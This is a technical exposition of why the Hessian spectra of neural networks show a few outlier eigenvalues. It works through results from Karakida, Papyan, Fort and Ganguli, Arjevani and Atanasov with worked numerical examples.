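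Karakida, Akaho and Amari worked out this case in a series of papers on the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a small parameter change alters a model's predictions. For squared error it equals G. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2018), in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, assumed random weights, width proportional to a large number M, and inputs drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution. The kernel of one output then has, up to a common factor, the value $\kappa_1$ on the diagonal and $\kappa_2$ everywhere else. They calculated both constants layer by layer from the activation function and the variances of the weights and biases. With T training examples, the largest eigenvalue of G is

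$$\lambda_{\max} = \alpha\Big(\frac{T-1}{T}\kappa_2 + \frac{1}{T}\kappa_1\Big)M,$$

where $\alpha$ depends on the relative widths of the layers. The average eigenvalue is $C\kappa_1/M$. As the network widens, the average therefore goes to zero while the maximum grows in proportion to M.

The formula also predicts the largest usable learning rate through the $2/\eta$ limit. Karakida and colleagues trained networks with ten outputs on 100 artificial examples, over a grid of widths and learning rates, and the runs above the predicted limit diverged. The growth with M depends on the parameter scaling. Under the usual scaling in tangent-kernel work, the largest eigenvalue of G settles at a fixed value, and the gap above the bulk grows with the number of examples instead.

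Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants*, cite the result that the top eigenvalue has C eigenvectors, which are the average gradients of the C logits. Moving the parameters along one of them raises one logit on all inputs. They then computed spectra for 100 untrained tanh networks with random weights, hidden layers of 200 units, ten outputs and 100 Gaussian inputs that were not divided into classes. The eigenvalues formed two separate groups in the histogram, and deleting the ten largest from each network left only the lower group.

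### A worked example

Take n = 1,000 examples and C = 10 outputs, and let $K_1$ have 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 everywhere else. Multiplying $K_1$ by the constant vector gives $1 + 999 \times 0.5 = 500.5$ in every entry, so 500.5 is an eigenvalue. For any vector whose entries sum to zero, the 0.5s contribute nothing except on the diagonal, and the eigenvalue is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. There are 999 independent vectors of this kind. Under squared error the nonzero eigenvalues of G are those of $K/n$, so dividing by 1,000 and counting each eigenvalue ten times gives

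- ten eigenvalues of 0.5005, and
- 9,990 eigenvalues of 0.0005.

The ten large eigenvalues are each 1,001 times the size of the others and together account for about half of the total curvature of 10. Atanasov and colleagues also saw ten outliers in their lazy network. With 10,000 examples, the bulk eigenvalues would drop to 0.00005 while the outliers would barely change, so the ratio between them grows with more data.

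At finite width the ten large eigenvalues are no longer exactly equal. To a good approximation they are the eigenvalues of the 10 × 10 matrix of inner products between the ten average gradients. At infinite width this matrix has about 0.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In a real network the diagonal entries differ a little and the others are not quite zero. With only two outputs, an inner product of 0.02 between their average gradients would change the eigenvalues from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.52 and 0.48.

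For C outputs with random overlaps, the largest eigenvalue shift is roughly $2\sqrt{C}$ times a typical overlap. If the overlaps are 3 percent of the diagonal entries, which is about $1/\sqrt{M}$ at a width of 1,000, ten outputs produce a cluster of eigenvalues from about 0.4 to 0.6, still hundreds of times larger than the bulk. By this estimate, the cluster breaks up when C is comparable to the width, because the spread is then as large as the eigenvalues themselves. For this case the 2018 paper gives only bounds, which leave open whether $\lambda_{\max}$ grows like M or as fast as M².

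### Cross-entropy leaves one outlier fewer

Cross-entropy weights the kernel by the matrix $A_i$. A network with zero output at the start predicts all ten classes with equal probability, so $A_i$ has nine eigenvalues of 0.1 and one of 0. Since $A_i$ is the same for all examples, each eigenvalue of G is the product of an eigenvalue of $A_i$ and one of $K_1/n$. In the example, G now has nine eigenvalues of 0.05005, a bulk of 8,991 eigenvalues of 0.00005, and 1,000 zeros. There is no tenth outlier because raising all ten logits together on every input does not change the softmax probabilities.

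A theorem in the 2019 spectra paper gives C large eigenvalues for cross-entropy as well, but there are only C − 1 when the number of examples grows along with the width. The last step of the proof evaluates the curvature along the average gradient of a single logit. However, the direction left for the C-th eigenvalue can be the sum of all C average gradients, along which the curvature is zero to leading order.

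Cross-entropy also spreads out the outliers. Karakida and colleagues found that the ten largest eigenvalues spread much more widely under cross-entropy than under squared error, and attributed this to the unequal eigenvalues of the softmax matrices. Suppose the network gives one class probability 0.55 and the other nine 0.05 each on every input. Then the softmax matrix $A_i$ has eigenvalues 0.275 once, 0.05 eight times and 0 once. With the same kernel as before, the example now has one outlier of about 0.138 and eight of about 0.025.

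These sizes change during training even if the kernel is fixed, because the predictions change. Karakida and colleagues trained a network with two outputs and hidden layers of 2,000 units on 100 artificial examples. The top eigenvalue of $\frac1n J^\top J$, which depends only on the kernel, stayed constant, while the top eigenvalue of G fell toward zero as the predictions approached the labels.

### When cross-entropy training stays lazy

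The kernel may not stay fixed under cross-entropy. With one-hot labels, the loss approaches its minimum only as the correct logit grows infinitely far above the others. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) proves that the outputs of fully connected and residual networks diverge if training continues indefinitely. Some parameters must then diverge too, whatever the network's width.

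Jacot and colleagues nevertheless use a constant kernel for cross-entropy. The two results are compatible because theirs covers a fixed training time, over which a sufficiently wide network stays lazy. A network of any given width still leaves the lazy regime eventually if training never stops.

*The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez et al., 2026) gives two conditions, either of which keeps a wide network close to its linear approximation however long it trains. The first is a penalty $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ with $\beta > 0$, which pulls the parameters back toward their initial values. With this penalty, the labels can be one-hot. The second condition needs no penalty but requires every class to have a positive target probability on every example, so that the ideal logits are finite. Label smoothing satisfies this by giving the wrong classes a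 small share of the probability. Under either condition, the gap between the network and its linearisation shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$, up to logarithmic factors. Without the penalty, the result for ordinary softmax applies to the logits after subtracting their mean.

The proof treats the softmax as part of the loss. If one counts it as the network's last layer, the kernel of the resulting probabilities changes during training even for very wide networks.

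To test the conditions, Plenk and colleagues trained a four-layer network to tell odd from even MNIST digits. With one-hot labels and no penalty, the kernel diverged. With label smoothing it converged, but to values noticeably different from its initial ones. They attribute this drift to the loss being only weakly curved, since the theorem then requires a larger width. With a penalty of $\beta = 0.01$, the kernel stayed almost constant, even at a fairly small width.

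The penalty is convenient for studying outliers because it adds $\beta$ to every Hessian eigenvalue and so leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Most published cross-entropy spectra come from the one-hot case, where the repeated-kernel argument is reliable only early in training.

### Changing the inputs, the outputs and the labels

In a wide lazy network trained with squared error, the number of outliers depends on the number of outputs and the mean of the kernel, not on the labels. One can check this by changing one part of the worked example at a time.

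| Change to the example | Loss | Largest eigenvalues of G |
|---|---|---|
| none | squared error | ten of 0.5005 |
| random labels | squared error | ten of 0.5005 |
| twenty outputs, ten classes | squared error | twenty of 0.5005 |
| twenty outputs, ten classes, uniform predictions | cross-entropy | nineteen of about 0.025 |
| mean over the data subtracted from each output | squared error | no outliers, 9,990 of 0.0005 |
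| ten clusters of inputs | squared error | ten of 0.5302, then ninety of 0.0302 |

Shuffling the labels changes nothing in the table, because G contains no labels under squared error and lazy training leaves G as it was at the start. Shuffling does change how fast the network learns, but the outliers have little to do with that. In the example, their eigenvectors are constant across inputs, so learning along them can only capture how common each class is. If the ten classes are equally frequent, the targets for one output are 100 ones and 900 zeros, and only a tenth of their squared length lies along the constant vector. A learning rate of about 2 removes that part of the error in one step. The other nine tenths, which includes everything needed to tell the classes apart, shrinks by only 0.1 percent per step.

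Under squared error, the number of outliers depends on the number of outputs, even when that differs from the number of classes. If a ten-class network has ten extra outputs whose target is zero on every example, it has twenty outliers, because each output contributes its own copy of $K_1$. A network that encodes the ten classes as the numbers 0 to 9 on a single output has one. Under cross-entropy, the labels affect the number of outliers through the network's predictions. A network with twenty outputs starts with nineteen outliers, but as it learns that ten of the classes never occur, their probabilities go to zero. If it then predicted the ten real classes with equal probability, nine outliers of 0.05005 would remain.

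Centring or whitening the inputs is usually not enough to remove the outliers. Karakida, Akaho and Amari used Gaussian inputs with mean zero and equal variance in every direction, and the outliers still appeared because of biases or activations with a nonzero mean. In their setting, the mean of the kernel vanishes if the network has no biases and an odd activation function such as tanh. Then $\kappa_2 = 0$ and the leading term of $\lambda_{\max}$ shrinks in proportion to 1/T as the number of examples T grows, so one must examine the smaller terms that the theory otherwise neglects.

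Centring the outputs works more generally. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *The Normalization Method for Alleviating Pathological Sharpness in Wide Neural Networks*, subtracted from each output its average over the training set. This also subtracts the average gradient, which is the outlier's eigenvector. In the worked example, the largest eigenvalue drops from 0.5005 to 0.0005, and the $2/\eta$ limit on the learning rate rises from about 4 to about 4,000. The reduction is this large only with many examples, because the bulk eigenvalues are inversely proportional to the number of examples. If that number stays fixed, the largest eigenvalue still grows in proportion to the width. If the number of examples grows with the width, the largest eigenvalue grows at most like the square root of the width, and in experiments with one output it stayed roughly constant.

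Batch normalization in the last layer includes this subtraction and has the same effect. The paper found that batch normalization in the middle layers does not remove the large eigenvalues in many settings, and that layer normalization, which rescales each example separately, does not remove them either. The image networks discussed earlier, whose outliers moved toward the bulk with batch normalization, normalize their hidden layers, so the theory for random wide networks does not directly explain that observation.

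The assumption that all off-diagonal entries are about equal is the least realistic one for real data, since similar inputs have similar gradients. Suppose the 1,000 inputs form ten clusters of 100, with a kernel value of 0.8 between two inputs in the same cluster and 0.5 between inputs in different clusters. Then $K_1/n$ has one eigenvalue of 0.5302, nine of 0.0302 for the differences between clusters, and 990 of 0.0002. With ten outputs, the full spectrum contains ten copies of each. The gap rule gives ten outliers, because the largest drop comes after the tenth eigenvalue. The ratio rule gives 100, because 0.0302 is 151 times 0.0002 but 0.5302 is only about 18 times 0.0302. With k clusters and C outputs, the two groups of larger eigenvalues have C and C(k−1) members. If the clusters are the classes, the sizes are C and C(C−1), as in the three-level spectrum of trained networks, but here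 they come from the geometry of the inputs and would not change if the inputs were relabelled.

Even the group of C outliers can disappear if the clusters have no common mean. *Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues, 2025) studies logistic regression on k Gaussian clusters, where several clusters may belong to one class. Each logit is the inner product of the input with a weight vector, so the model is exactly linear in its parameters, R is zero and the kernel is the inner product of two inputs. If the cluster centres point in different directions, each gives $K_1$ one large eigenvalue, provided the clusters are tight enough for these eigenvalues to exceed the noise.

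In the part of the Hessian that belongs to a single output, the outlier at initialization has multiplicity k. Early in training, it splits into one eigenvalue that grows and k−1 that shrink. A linear model's kernel cannot change, so the split comes entirely from the softmax predictions.

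## Class structure in the gradients of trained networks

The repeated-kernel argument requires a wide network whose output gradients keep their initial values. A VGG11 trained for 350 passes through CIFAR-10 doesn't meet these conditions, yet its spectrum still has about ten outliers. As in the original argument, these outliers belong to the Gauss-Newton term G, which contains only first derivatives of the logits. But the argument doesn't explain why those derivatives overlap so strongly after training. Papyan (2019) explained the overlap in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* by sorting the gradients by class.

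### Averages over examples, classes and candidate classes

Take training example i with predicted probabilities $p_i$, and let $e_k$ be the one-hot vector of class k. Define

$$g_{ik} = J_i^\top (p_i - e_k).$$

This is the gradient that the cross-entropy loss would have on example i if its label were k. For the true class it is the ordinary training gradient, and for every other candidate class it is hypothetical. Multiplying out shows that $\sum_k p_{ik}(p_i-e_k)(p_i-e_k)^\top = \mathrm{diag}(p_i) - p_ip_i^\top$, which is the softmax matrix $A_i$. Therefore

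$$G = \frac1n\sum_i\sum_k p_{ik}\, g_{ik}\,g_{ik}^\top .$$

G is a weighted average of outer products of vectors indexed by the example, its true class c and the candidate class k. It is a second moment rather than a covariance, because the formula does not subtract the mean. A nonzero mean can therefore produce an outlier in the spectrum, as the average gradient of each logit does in the lazy limit.

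Papyan's 2020 paper averages at two levels. Fixing c and k and averaging over the examples of class c, with the weights $p_{ik}/n$, gives a group mean $g_{c,k}$ with total weight $w_{c,k}$. Averaging these group means over the wrong candidates $k \neq c$ gives the class mean $g_c$, with total weight $w_c$. G then splits exactly into four matrices:

- $G_{\text{class}} = \sum_c w_c\, g_c g_c^\top$, from the C class means;
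- $G_{\text{cross}} = \sum_c\sum_{k\neq c} w_{c,k}(g_{c,k}-g_c)(g_{c,k}-g_c)^\top$, from the differences among the group means of one class;
- $G_{\text{within}}$, from the scatter of single examples around their group mean;
- $G_{\text{same}} = \sum_c w_{c,c}\, g_{c,c}g_{c,c}^\top$, from the ordinary training gradients.

Papyan attributes the C outliers to the class means, the cross-class group to $G_{\text{cross}}$, and the bulk of G to the scatter. The cross-class group has C(C−2) members rather than C(C−1), because the C−1 differences within each class in $G_{\text{cross}}$ have a weighted sum of zero and so span at most C−2 directions. For ten classes, this gives 80 members.

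$G_{\text{same}}$ adds no new directions. For every example, $\sum_k p_{ik}g_{ik} = J_i^\top(p_i-p_i) = 0$, and averaging this over a class gives $w_{c,c}\,g_{c,c} = -w_c\,g_c$. The mean training gradient of a class, $g_{c,c}$, therefore points exactly opposite to the class mean $g_c$. Under cross-entropy with $C = 10$ classes, the group means can produce at most $C(C-1) = 90$ nonzero eigenvalues, ten of them outliers. The last ten eigenvalues, which Papyan attributes to $G_{\text{same}}$ and describes as too small to plot, are exactly zero.

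The same identity explains why the loss gradient lies mostly in the span of the top C eigenvectors, an observation that Papyan credits to Guy Gur-Ari and collaborators. Once the network gives nearly every example a probability close to 1 for its true class, the gradient is approximately $\sum_c w_{c,c}\,g_{c,c} = -\sum_c w_c\,g_c$, a combination of the C class means that produce the outliers.

### Removing one piece at a time

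Papyan tested these assignments with knock-outs, the 2020 paper's term for removing a matrix from the sum, either by subtracting it or by projecting out the directions it spans, and checking which feature of the histogram disappears.

The test on the whole Hessian used a VGG11 trained on MNIST with 5,000 images per class. Removing G from the Hessian eliminated the outliers, while removing the residual term R left them in place and shrank the bulk considerably. Most of the bulk's width therefore comes from R.

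To study the parts of G, Papyan used a VGG11 trained on 136 CIFAR-10 images per class and plotted the spectrum of the logarithm of G, which has three separate clusters. Removing $G_{\text{class}}$ eliminated the ten large eigenvalues on the right, removing $G_{\text{cross}}$ eliminated a small cluster on the left, and removing $G_{\text{within}}$ eliminated the main cluster in the middle. Removing $G_{\text{same}}$ had no clear effect. By the identity above, $G_{\text{same}}$ should be only about 1 percent as large as $G_{\text{class}}$ when the average confidence is 99 percent.

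Papyan judged all these effects by eye, and the text gives no eigenvalue sizes before and after projection. The test is also limited because projecting out any ten vectors that span the space of the top ten eigenvectors would remove the outliers, whatever the origin of those vectors. The class means are still informative because Papyan computed them by averaging alone, without any eigenvectors, but a different set of averages with the same span would also pass the test.

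The 2019 paper offers a more quantitative check. Papyan trained three networks (VGG11, ResNet18 and DenseNet40) on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, with 20 training-set sizes from 10 to 5,000 images per class. Searching over 100 learning rates, as in 2018, brought the total to 18,000 runs. The C predicted outliers are the eigenvalues of a C × C matrix of inner products between class means. They came close to the measured top eigenvalues of G, which were always somewhat larger because the scatter can only add to them. Including the differences among group means usually changed the prediction very little.

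The gradient of a layer's weights on one example is the outer product of the activations entering the layer and the error signal backpropagated to it. In the 2020 paper, Papyan found that a class mean of the gradients is roughly the product of the class means of these two factors. In a fully connected network with eight layers of 2,048 units, the class means of the activations stood out from the scatter only in the later layers. The error signals also had the clearest class structure in those layers and lost it as they propagated back to the input.

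KFAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), an approximation of G that optimizers use, provides further evidence. It averages the activations and the error signals separately over all examples, then multiplies the two results. Papyan found that the outliers of the KFAC matrix differed greatly from those of G. On CIFAR-10, a variant that treats each class separately matched the outliers almost perfectly in the last two layers, but did no better than KFAC in the second layer. So at least in the deep layers, activations and errors vary together by class, and an approximation that ignores this gets the outliers wrong.

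### Grouping by logit

Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, measured the average cosine between pairs of raw logit gradients, $\nabla f_k(x_i)$. Gradients of the same logit were similar on different inputs, whatever the inputs' classes, and slightly more similar when both inputs belonged to that logit's class. Gradients of two different logits were almost perpendicular. These patterns held for fully connected and convolutional networks, for ReLU and tanh units, on several datasets, and both at initialization and after training.

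This is the overlap pattern that the lazy limit produces at great width, now measured in ordinary networks after training. It leads to a simple model of G. Write each logit gradient as a mean $c_k$ that depends only on the logit, plus random noise for each example. Then G is approximately

$$\sum_{k,l} c_k\,\bar A_{kl}\,c_l^\top + \text{noise}, \qquad \bar A = \frac1n\sum_i A_i .$$

Fort and Ganguli simulated this with 300 examples, ten classes and 1,000 parameters, and chose the noise so that two gradients of the same logit had a cosine of 0.67, as in their measurements. Outliers appeared because the part built from the means was strong enough to be distinguishable from the noise. In the simulation, 71 percent of the squared length of the loss gradient lay along the top ten eigenvectors.

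The model also reproduces the rise and fall of the sharpness during training. In a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the logit gradients grew longer over training, which raises the eigenvalues. The logits also spread out more, so the predictions became more confident and $\bar A$ shrank. When Fort and Ganguli increased the gradient length and the logit spread together in the simulation, the top eigenvalue first grew and then fell.

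The simulated spectrum had C−1 outliers. Fort and Ganguli state, without showing the data, that there are C outliers if the means $c_k$ have different lengths. Under their formula, the means cannot produce the additional outlier, because every row of $\bar A$ sums to zero and the first term therefore has rank at most C−1, whatever the lengths of the $c_k$. The additional outlier would have to come from the noise or from a dependence on the true class. The model leaves out that dependence, so it also has no cross-class group of eigenvalues, while Papyan found about 80 such eigenvalues in VGG11.

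Grouping by class and grouping by logit are compatible descriptions of the top eigenvectors. If the network is confident, $g_{c,k}$ is close to $\nabla f_c - \nabla f_k$ on the examples of class c. The class mean $g_c$ is then the gradient of the correct logit minus the average gradient of the wrong ones, so the C class means and the C logit means span nearly the same space. Papyan's knock-outs therefore cannot distinguish the two groupings.

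### A block-kernel example

The two groupings differ in the sizes and counts of their eigenvalues. The earlier example with ten clusters of inputs illustrates this for squared error if the clusters are the C = 10 classes and the kernel value within a class is 0.6 instead of 0.8. The example does not model any particular network. The ten outputs still share one kernel $K_1$ for n = 1,000 examples, with 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 between classes. Its eigenvalues are $1 + 99\times0.6 + 900\times0.5 = 510.4$ for the constant vector, $1 + 99\times0.6 - 100\times0.5 = 10.4$ for the nine differences between classes, and $1-0.6 = 0.4$ for the 990 differences within classes.

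Dividing by n and counting each eigenvalue once per output gives the spectrum of G, which has 10 eigenvalues of 0.5104, 90 of 0.0104 and 9,900 of 0.0004. The ten outliers come from the average gradient of each logit over all examples, the grouping Fort and Ganguli use. The 90 eigenvalues of 0.0104 come from how each logit's gradient varies with the true class. Averaging over the ten logits for each class instead would recover only one of the ten outliers.

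Adding examples again shrinks only the 9,900 smallest eigenvalues. This may explain why the cross-class group of VGG11 merged with the main bulk as the number of examples grew, since the bulk moves down towards the cross-class group, which stays in place.

The counts change under cross-entropy when predictions are confident. If the network gives probability $1-\varepsilon$ to the correct class and $\varepsilon/9$ to each of the others, then for small $\varepsilon$ every softmax matrix $A_i$ has one eigenvalue of $10\varepsilon/9$, eight of $\varepsilon/9$ and one of zero. The spectrum of G then depends on how similar the gradients of different classes are. In the table, the similarity within classes stays at 0.6 and the similarity between classes varies. The eigenvalues are in units of $\varepsilon$, and the bulk reaches 0.00044.

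| Similarity between classes | Eigenvalues above the bulk |
|---|---|
| 0.6 (class makes no difference) | 9 of 0.134 |
| 0.5 | 9 of 0.118, 1 of 0.012, 9 of 0.0055, 71 of 0.0012 |
| 0 (classes share nothing) | 10 of 0.067, 80 of 0.0067 |

The top row is Fort and Ganguli's model, with C−1 outliers and no further group. The bottom row is Papyan's pattern, with C outliers and C²−2C intermediate eigenvalues. In between, the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth the size of the other nine, and whether to count it as an outlier is a judgment call. This may be one reason some published counts are C−1 and others are C.

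In the example, the class means account for all of each outlier eigenvalue when the classes share nothing, but only five ninths when class makes no difference, with differences among the group means supplying the rest. In Papyan's 2019 paper, the class means alone usually came very close to the full prediction. Trained networks are therefore closer to the case where the classes share nothing, provided they spread their errors fairly evenly over the wrong classes.

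Papyan also tracked the group means during training, in a VGG16 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet, using two-dimensional maps of ten randomly chosen classes. The group means clustered by candidate class in the first epochs, then by true class from about epoch 10 in VGG16 and epoch 18 in ResNet50. The early clustering comes from the softmax. While all predicted probabilities are nearly equal, $g_{c,k}$ is the average logit gradient minus $\nabla f_k$, and this difference depends on the candidate class and hardly on the true class.

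Confidence alone does not explain the later stage. If logit gradients did not depend on the true class, two group means would have a cosine of 0.5 whether they shared the true class c or the candidate class k. The logit gradients must therefore be more similar within a true class than between classes, but a small difference is enough. With kernel values of 0.6 within a class and 0.5 between classes, the cosines are 0.50 for a shared true class and 0.41 for a shared candidate. The maps come from t-SNE, which keeps neighbours together but distorts distances, so they cannot show how tight the clusters are.

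### An explanation from broken symmetry

Arjevani (2026) rejects this line of explanation and instead derives the clusters from symmetry. Arjevani objects that averaging gradients decomposes a spectrum after the fact, that random models such as Fort and Ganguli's start from the structure they are meant to explain, and that an argument about G does not cover cases where R matters.

Suppose a rotation or permutation T of the parameters leaves the Hessian unchanged, so that $T^\top H T = H$. If $Hq = \lambda q$, then $H(Tq) = \lambda (Tq)$, so the eigenvalue $\lambda$ occurs at least twice whenever $Tq$ is not a multiple of $q$. A large group of such symmetries forces many eigenvalues to coincide. In the block example, swapping any two classes leaves the kernel unchanged, so the nine eigenvalues for differences between classes are equal.

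Arjevani finds symmetries of the Hessian by combining a symmetry of the data with a matching change in the direction along which one perturbs the weights. Swapping hidden units is usually not enough, because it changes the weights even though it never changes the network's function. For the two clusters centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), swapping the two input coordinates does not change the data distribution. At the minimum that training finds, swapping the two columns of a perturbation of the first layer cancels the effect of the input swap on the network's derivative. Swapping those columns therefore leaves the Hessian unchanged.

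Real problems are rarely exactly symmetric, so Arjevani obtains the k−1 outliers by splitting a repeated eigenvalue of a nearby symmetric problem. For k Gaussian clusters with random centres in k dimensions, the nearby problem replaces the centres with the closest set of perpendicular unit vectors, which makes all classes interchangeable. With 15 clusters and 30 units in each hidden layer, the network has 1,800 weights, and 960 Hessian eigenvalues are exactly zero at the symmetric minimum. Of the rest, only 2k−1 (29 in this case) stay away from zero as k grows. The large families of remaining directions have eigenvalues of at most 32/k.

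The symmetry and class-mean accounts agree on the block example. Arjevani analyses a simplified model, with squared error, that treats the last-layer representation of every example as a free parameter. If each class has collapsed to one representation and the classes sit symmetrically, then with ten classes and 1,000 examples there are ten single eigenvalues, ten that each occur nine times and ten that each occur 990 times, which gives the block example's counts of 10, 90 and 9,900. A kernel that stays the same when two examples of a class, or two whole classes, are swapped can only have the three values of the block example. This symmetry determines the number of eigenvalues in each group, and the similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 determine their sizes.

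Arjevani's evidence from real data is more limited. In a three-layer network trained on MNIST with squared error, the hidden representations had an approximate symmetry under permutations of the ten digits. Arjevani gradually changed the measure of length in parameter space from one that respects this symmetry to the ordinary one. The eigenvalues started in narrow bands and spread into the observed clusters. The test covered only the last layer and the last two layers, and the two-layer case needed a fitted change of coordinates. The permutations come from the class means of the hidden activations, so the symmetry in this network depends on much the same averages as Papyan's account.

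### Experiments that could separate the accounts

Regression is the hardest case for class-based explanations. Class means and logit means do not explain why the number of outliers in Arjevani's one-output task grows with the input dimension d, since there is only one logit to average. Part of the kernel argument still applies. In a normalized version of the task, one eigenvalue grows like d², as expected from one output with a large average gradient, and the other growing eigenvalues are of order d. A knock-out experiment could show whether some other average gradient, such as the average over inputs for which a given coordinate is positive, explains the order-d eigenvalues. If so, the class-based explanation would be a special case of a more general rule about grouped gradients, and the outliers would not require symmetry.

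Unequal classes are a harder case for Arjevani's derivation of the outliers than for Papyan's formulas. Papyan's formulas allow each class its own weight and mean, though Papyan studied only balanced data. Arjevani's derivation relies on a nearby problem in which the classes are interchangeable. If some classes had a hundred times as many examples as others, or if several were near-duplicates, the nearest such problem would be far away. Outliers that still matched the eigenvalues of the class means would favour Papyan. The fine-tuned ResNet-50 of Vigna and Bontemps already shows signs of this difficulty, because its eight clear outliers span a forty-fold range, which is hard to describe as the slight splitting of one repeated eigenvalue.

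Training on random labels would help separate the class grouping from the logit grouping. Examples that share a random label have nothing else in common before training, so any class similarity in their gradients must come from training. A network that memorized the labels without developing class similarity would have C−1 outliers and no cross-class group, as in the top row of the table. If the network did develop class similarity, the cross-class eigenvalues should emerge from the bulk during training.

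## The experiment in which the outliers disappear

The explanations so far assume that the trained network has outliers. Atanasov and colleagues trained the same small image network at many values of the richness $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 10^{-5}$, it kept ten distinct outliers throughout training. At $\gamma = 10^4$, it ended training with many large eigenvalues and no gap separating a few from the rest. The finding takes up one figure and one paragraph in a 2025 ICLR paper mostly about learning rates, so its weight depends on exactly what they measured.

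### The sweep over richness and learning rate

Atanasov and colleagues tested 21 values of $\gamma$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^5$, two for every factor of ten. At each value, they started with a learning rate of $10^{10}$ or more, lowered it until training stopped diverging, and then tried even smaller rates. One such sweep took about 150 training runs.

The experiment used fully connected networks with two to four layers, a convolutional network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, residual networks and vision transformers. All were trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, using a fresh batch of images at every step so that overfitting to repeated data could not affect the results. This required large datasets. The digit images were a million MNIST-like examples generated with a diffusion model, and the photographs came from CIFAR-5M, a set of six million images in the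 style of CIFAR-10. One pass through CIFAR-5M in batches of 256 takes about 23,000 steps. TinyImageNet is smaller, so its images were varied with random rotations and crops.

The networks use a parameterization that also divides the output by the width $N$ and multiplies the learning rate by $N$. Changes in the hidden activations then do not shrink as the network widens, which leaves $\gamma$ as the main control on feature learning. At very small $\gamma$, the weight updates became as small as $10^{-6}$, close to the rounding error of 32-bit floating-point numbers, so reliable curves below $\gamma = 10^{-3}$ required double precision.

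The largest learning rate that still converged grew like $\gamma^2$ for small $\gamma$ and like $\gamma^{2/L}$ for large $\gamma$, where L is the number of weight layers. There is also a lower limit, because a network trained too slowly makes little progress in T steps. At large $\gamma$ this limit is about $\gamma/T$, which grows faster than the upper limit if L is at least 3. With four layers the two limits meet at roughly $\gamma = T^2$, and above that no learning rate works. In lazy networks, a learning rate slightly above the stable range produces a "catapult", in which the loss rises sharply and the network then settles in a region of lower sharpness. So a small $\gamma$ keeps the Hessian fixed only if the learning rate is not too high.

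### Ten outliers at one end and none at the other

The main Hessian figure comes from a single convolutional network with four layers and width 96, trained on CIFAR-5M with squared error. PyHessian computes the eigenvalues on the same batch of 512 images throughout training. One panel plots the 20 largest eigenvalues at the end of training against $\gamma$. Another plots the sharpness over time for eleven values of $\gamma$. The last two plot individual eigenvalues over time, numbered from 1 to 20 in the legends, one for $\gamma = 10^{-5}$ and one for $\gamma = 10^4$.

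In the lazy network, ten of the twenty eigenvalues stay above the others, and none of the twenty changes during training. The repeated-kernel argument predicts this for any wide lazy network with ten outputs and squared error. In the rich network, the eigenvalues grow during training, and late in training no small group is separated from the rest. Atanasov and colleagues write that "a very extensive number of eigenvalues grow to large scale."

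The two time panels scale the eigenvalues differently. The lazy panel plots $\gamma^2\lambda$ and the rich panel plots $\gamma^{2/L}\lambda$, which brings both into the range of thousandths. The raw eigenvalues differ by a factor of several hundred billion.

Lazy and rich networks also learn different functions, so their spectra describe different solutions to the same task. For the same architecture and dataset, the team compared the outputs that pairs of networks gave to the correct class on held-out images. The correlation was 0.99 between two lazy networks ($\gamma$ of 0.001 and 0.01), 0.96 between two rich ones (100 and 1,000), and 0.71 between a lazy and a rich one (0.01 and 100). Given enough training steps, the rich networks were at least as accurate as those at $\gamma = 1$.

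### The size of the sharpness

The one-weight network $f = w^L$ introduced earlier reproduces the two learning-rate limits. Its loss is $\mathcal{L}(w) = \tfrac12(\tilde f - 1)^2$ with $\tilde f = (w^L-1)/\gamma$, and differentiating twice gives

$$\mathcal{L}''(w) = \underbrace{\frac{L^2 w^{2L-2}}{\gamma^2}}_{G} \;+\; \underbrace{(\tilde f - 1)\,\frac{L(L-1)\,w^{L-2}}{\gamma}}_{R}.$$

At the minimum $\tilde f = 1$, so R vanishes and $w = (1+\gamma)^{1/L}$. Substituting this into G gives the sharpness:

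$$\lambda = \frac{L^2\,(1+\gamma)^{2-2/L}}{\gamma^2} \approx \begin{cases} L^2\,\gamma^{-2} & \text{if } \gamma \ll 1,\\ L^2\,\gamma^{-2/L} & \text{if } \gamma \gg 1.\end{cases}$$

The $2/\eta$ limit then gives the two learning-rate scalings. In the one-weight model with four layers, the sharpness is $1.6\times10^{11}$ at $\gamma = 10^{-5}$ and 0.16 at $\gamma = 10^4$, a ratio of $10^{12}$. The vertical axes of the two time panels imply a ratio of about $5\times10^{11}$ for the convolutional network, so the agreement is good for such a simple model.

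The model can't be used to study the number of large eigenvalues, because it is a chain of L weights with one output and one training example. G therefore has rank one, and at the minimum the Hessian has a single nonzero eigenvalue for every value of $\gamma$.

Networks with many outputs can follow the same law. Singh and colleagues found that the sharpness of a balanced linear network that fits its labels is proportional to $\|Y\|^{2-2/L}$, where $Y$ is the matrix of labels. If the initial output is negligible, dividing the output by $\gamma$ has the same effect as multiplying $Y$ by $\gamma$ and dividing the Hessian by $\gamma^2$. The sharpness then scales as $\gamma^{2-2/L}/\gamma^2 = \gamma^{-2/L}$. In their setting, with ten equally common classes, a hundred eigenvalues share this largest value. The measured exponent is therefore consistent with either one large eigenvalue or a hundred.

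### The plateau and the sudden sharpening

At large $\gamma$ the loss hardly changes for a long time, then drops abruptly, sometimes in several steps. The one-weight model explains the delay. While the output is still near zero the error is about 1, and gradient descent moves the weight at the rate $\eta L w^{L-1}/\gamma$. For three or more layers the solution is

$$w(t) = \Big(1 - \frac{L(L-2)\,\eta t}{\gamma}\Big)^{-1/(L-2)},$$

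which barely moves at first and shoots up as t approaches $\gamma/(\eta L(L-2))$.

With four layers, $\gamma = 10^4$ and a learning rate of 10, just under the stability limit of 12.5, the weight grows from 1 to 5 in about 120 steps. By then the output has covered only 6 percent of the distance to its target, and the loss has fallen by 12 percent. About six steps later, the weight reaches 10, the output reaches the target, and G has grown 64-fold, from 0.0025 to 0.16. The sharpening and the loss drop happen together because the growing weight causes both.

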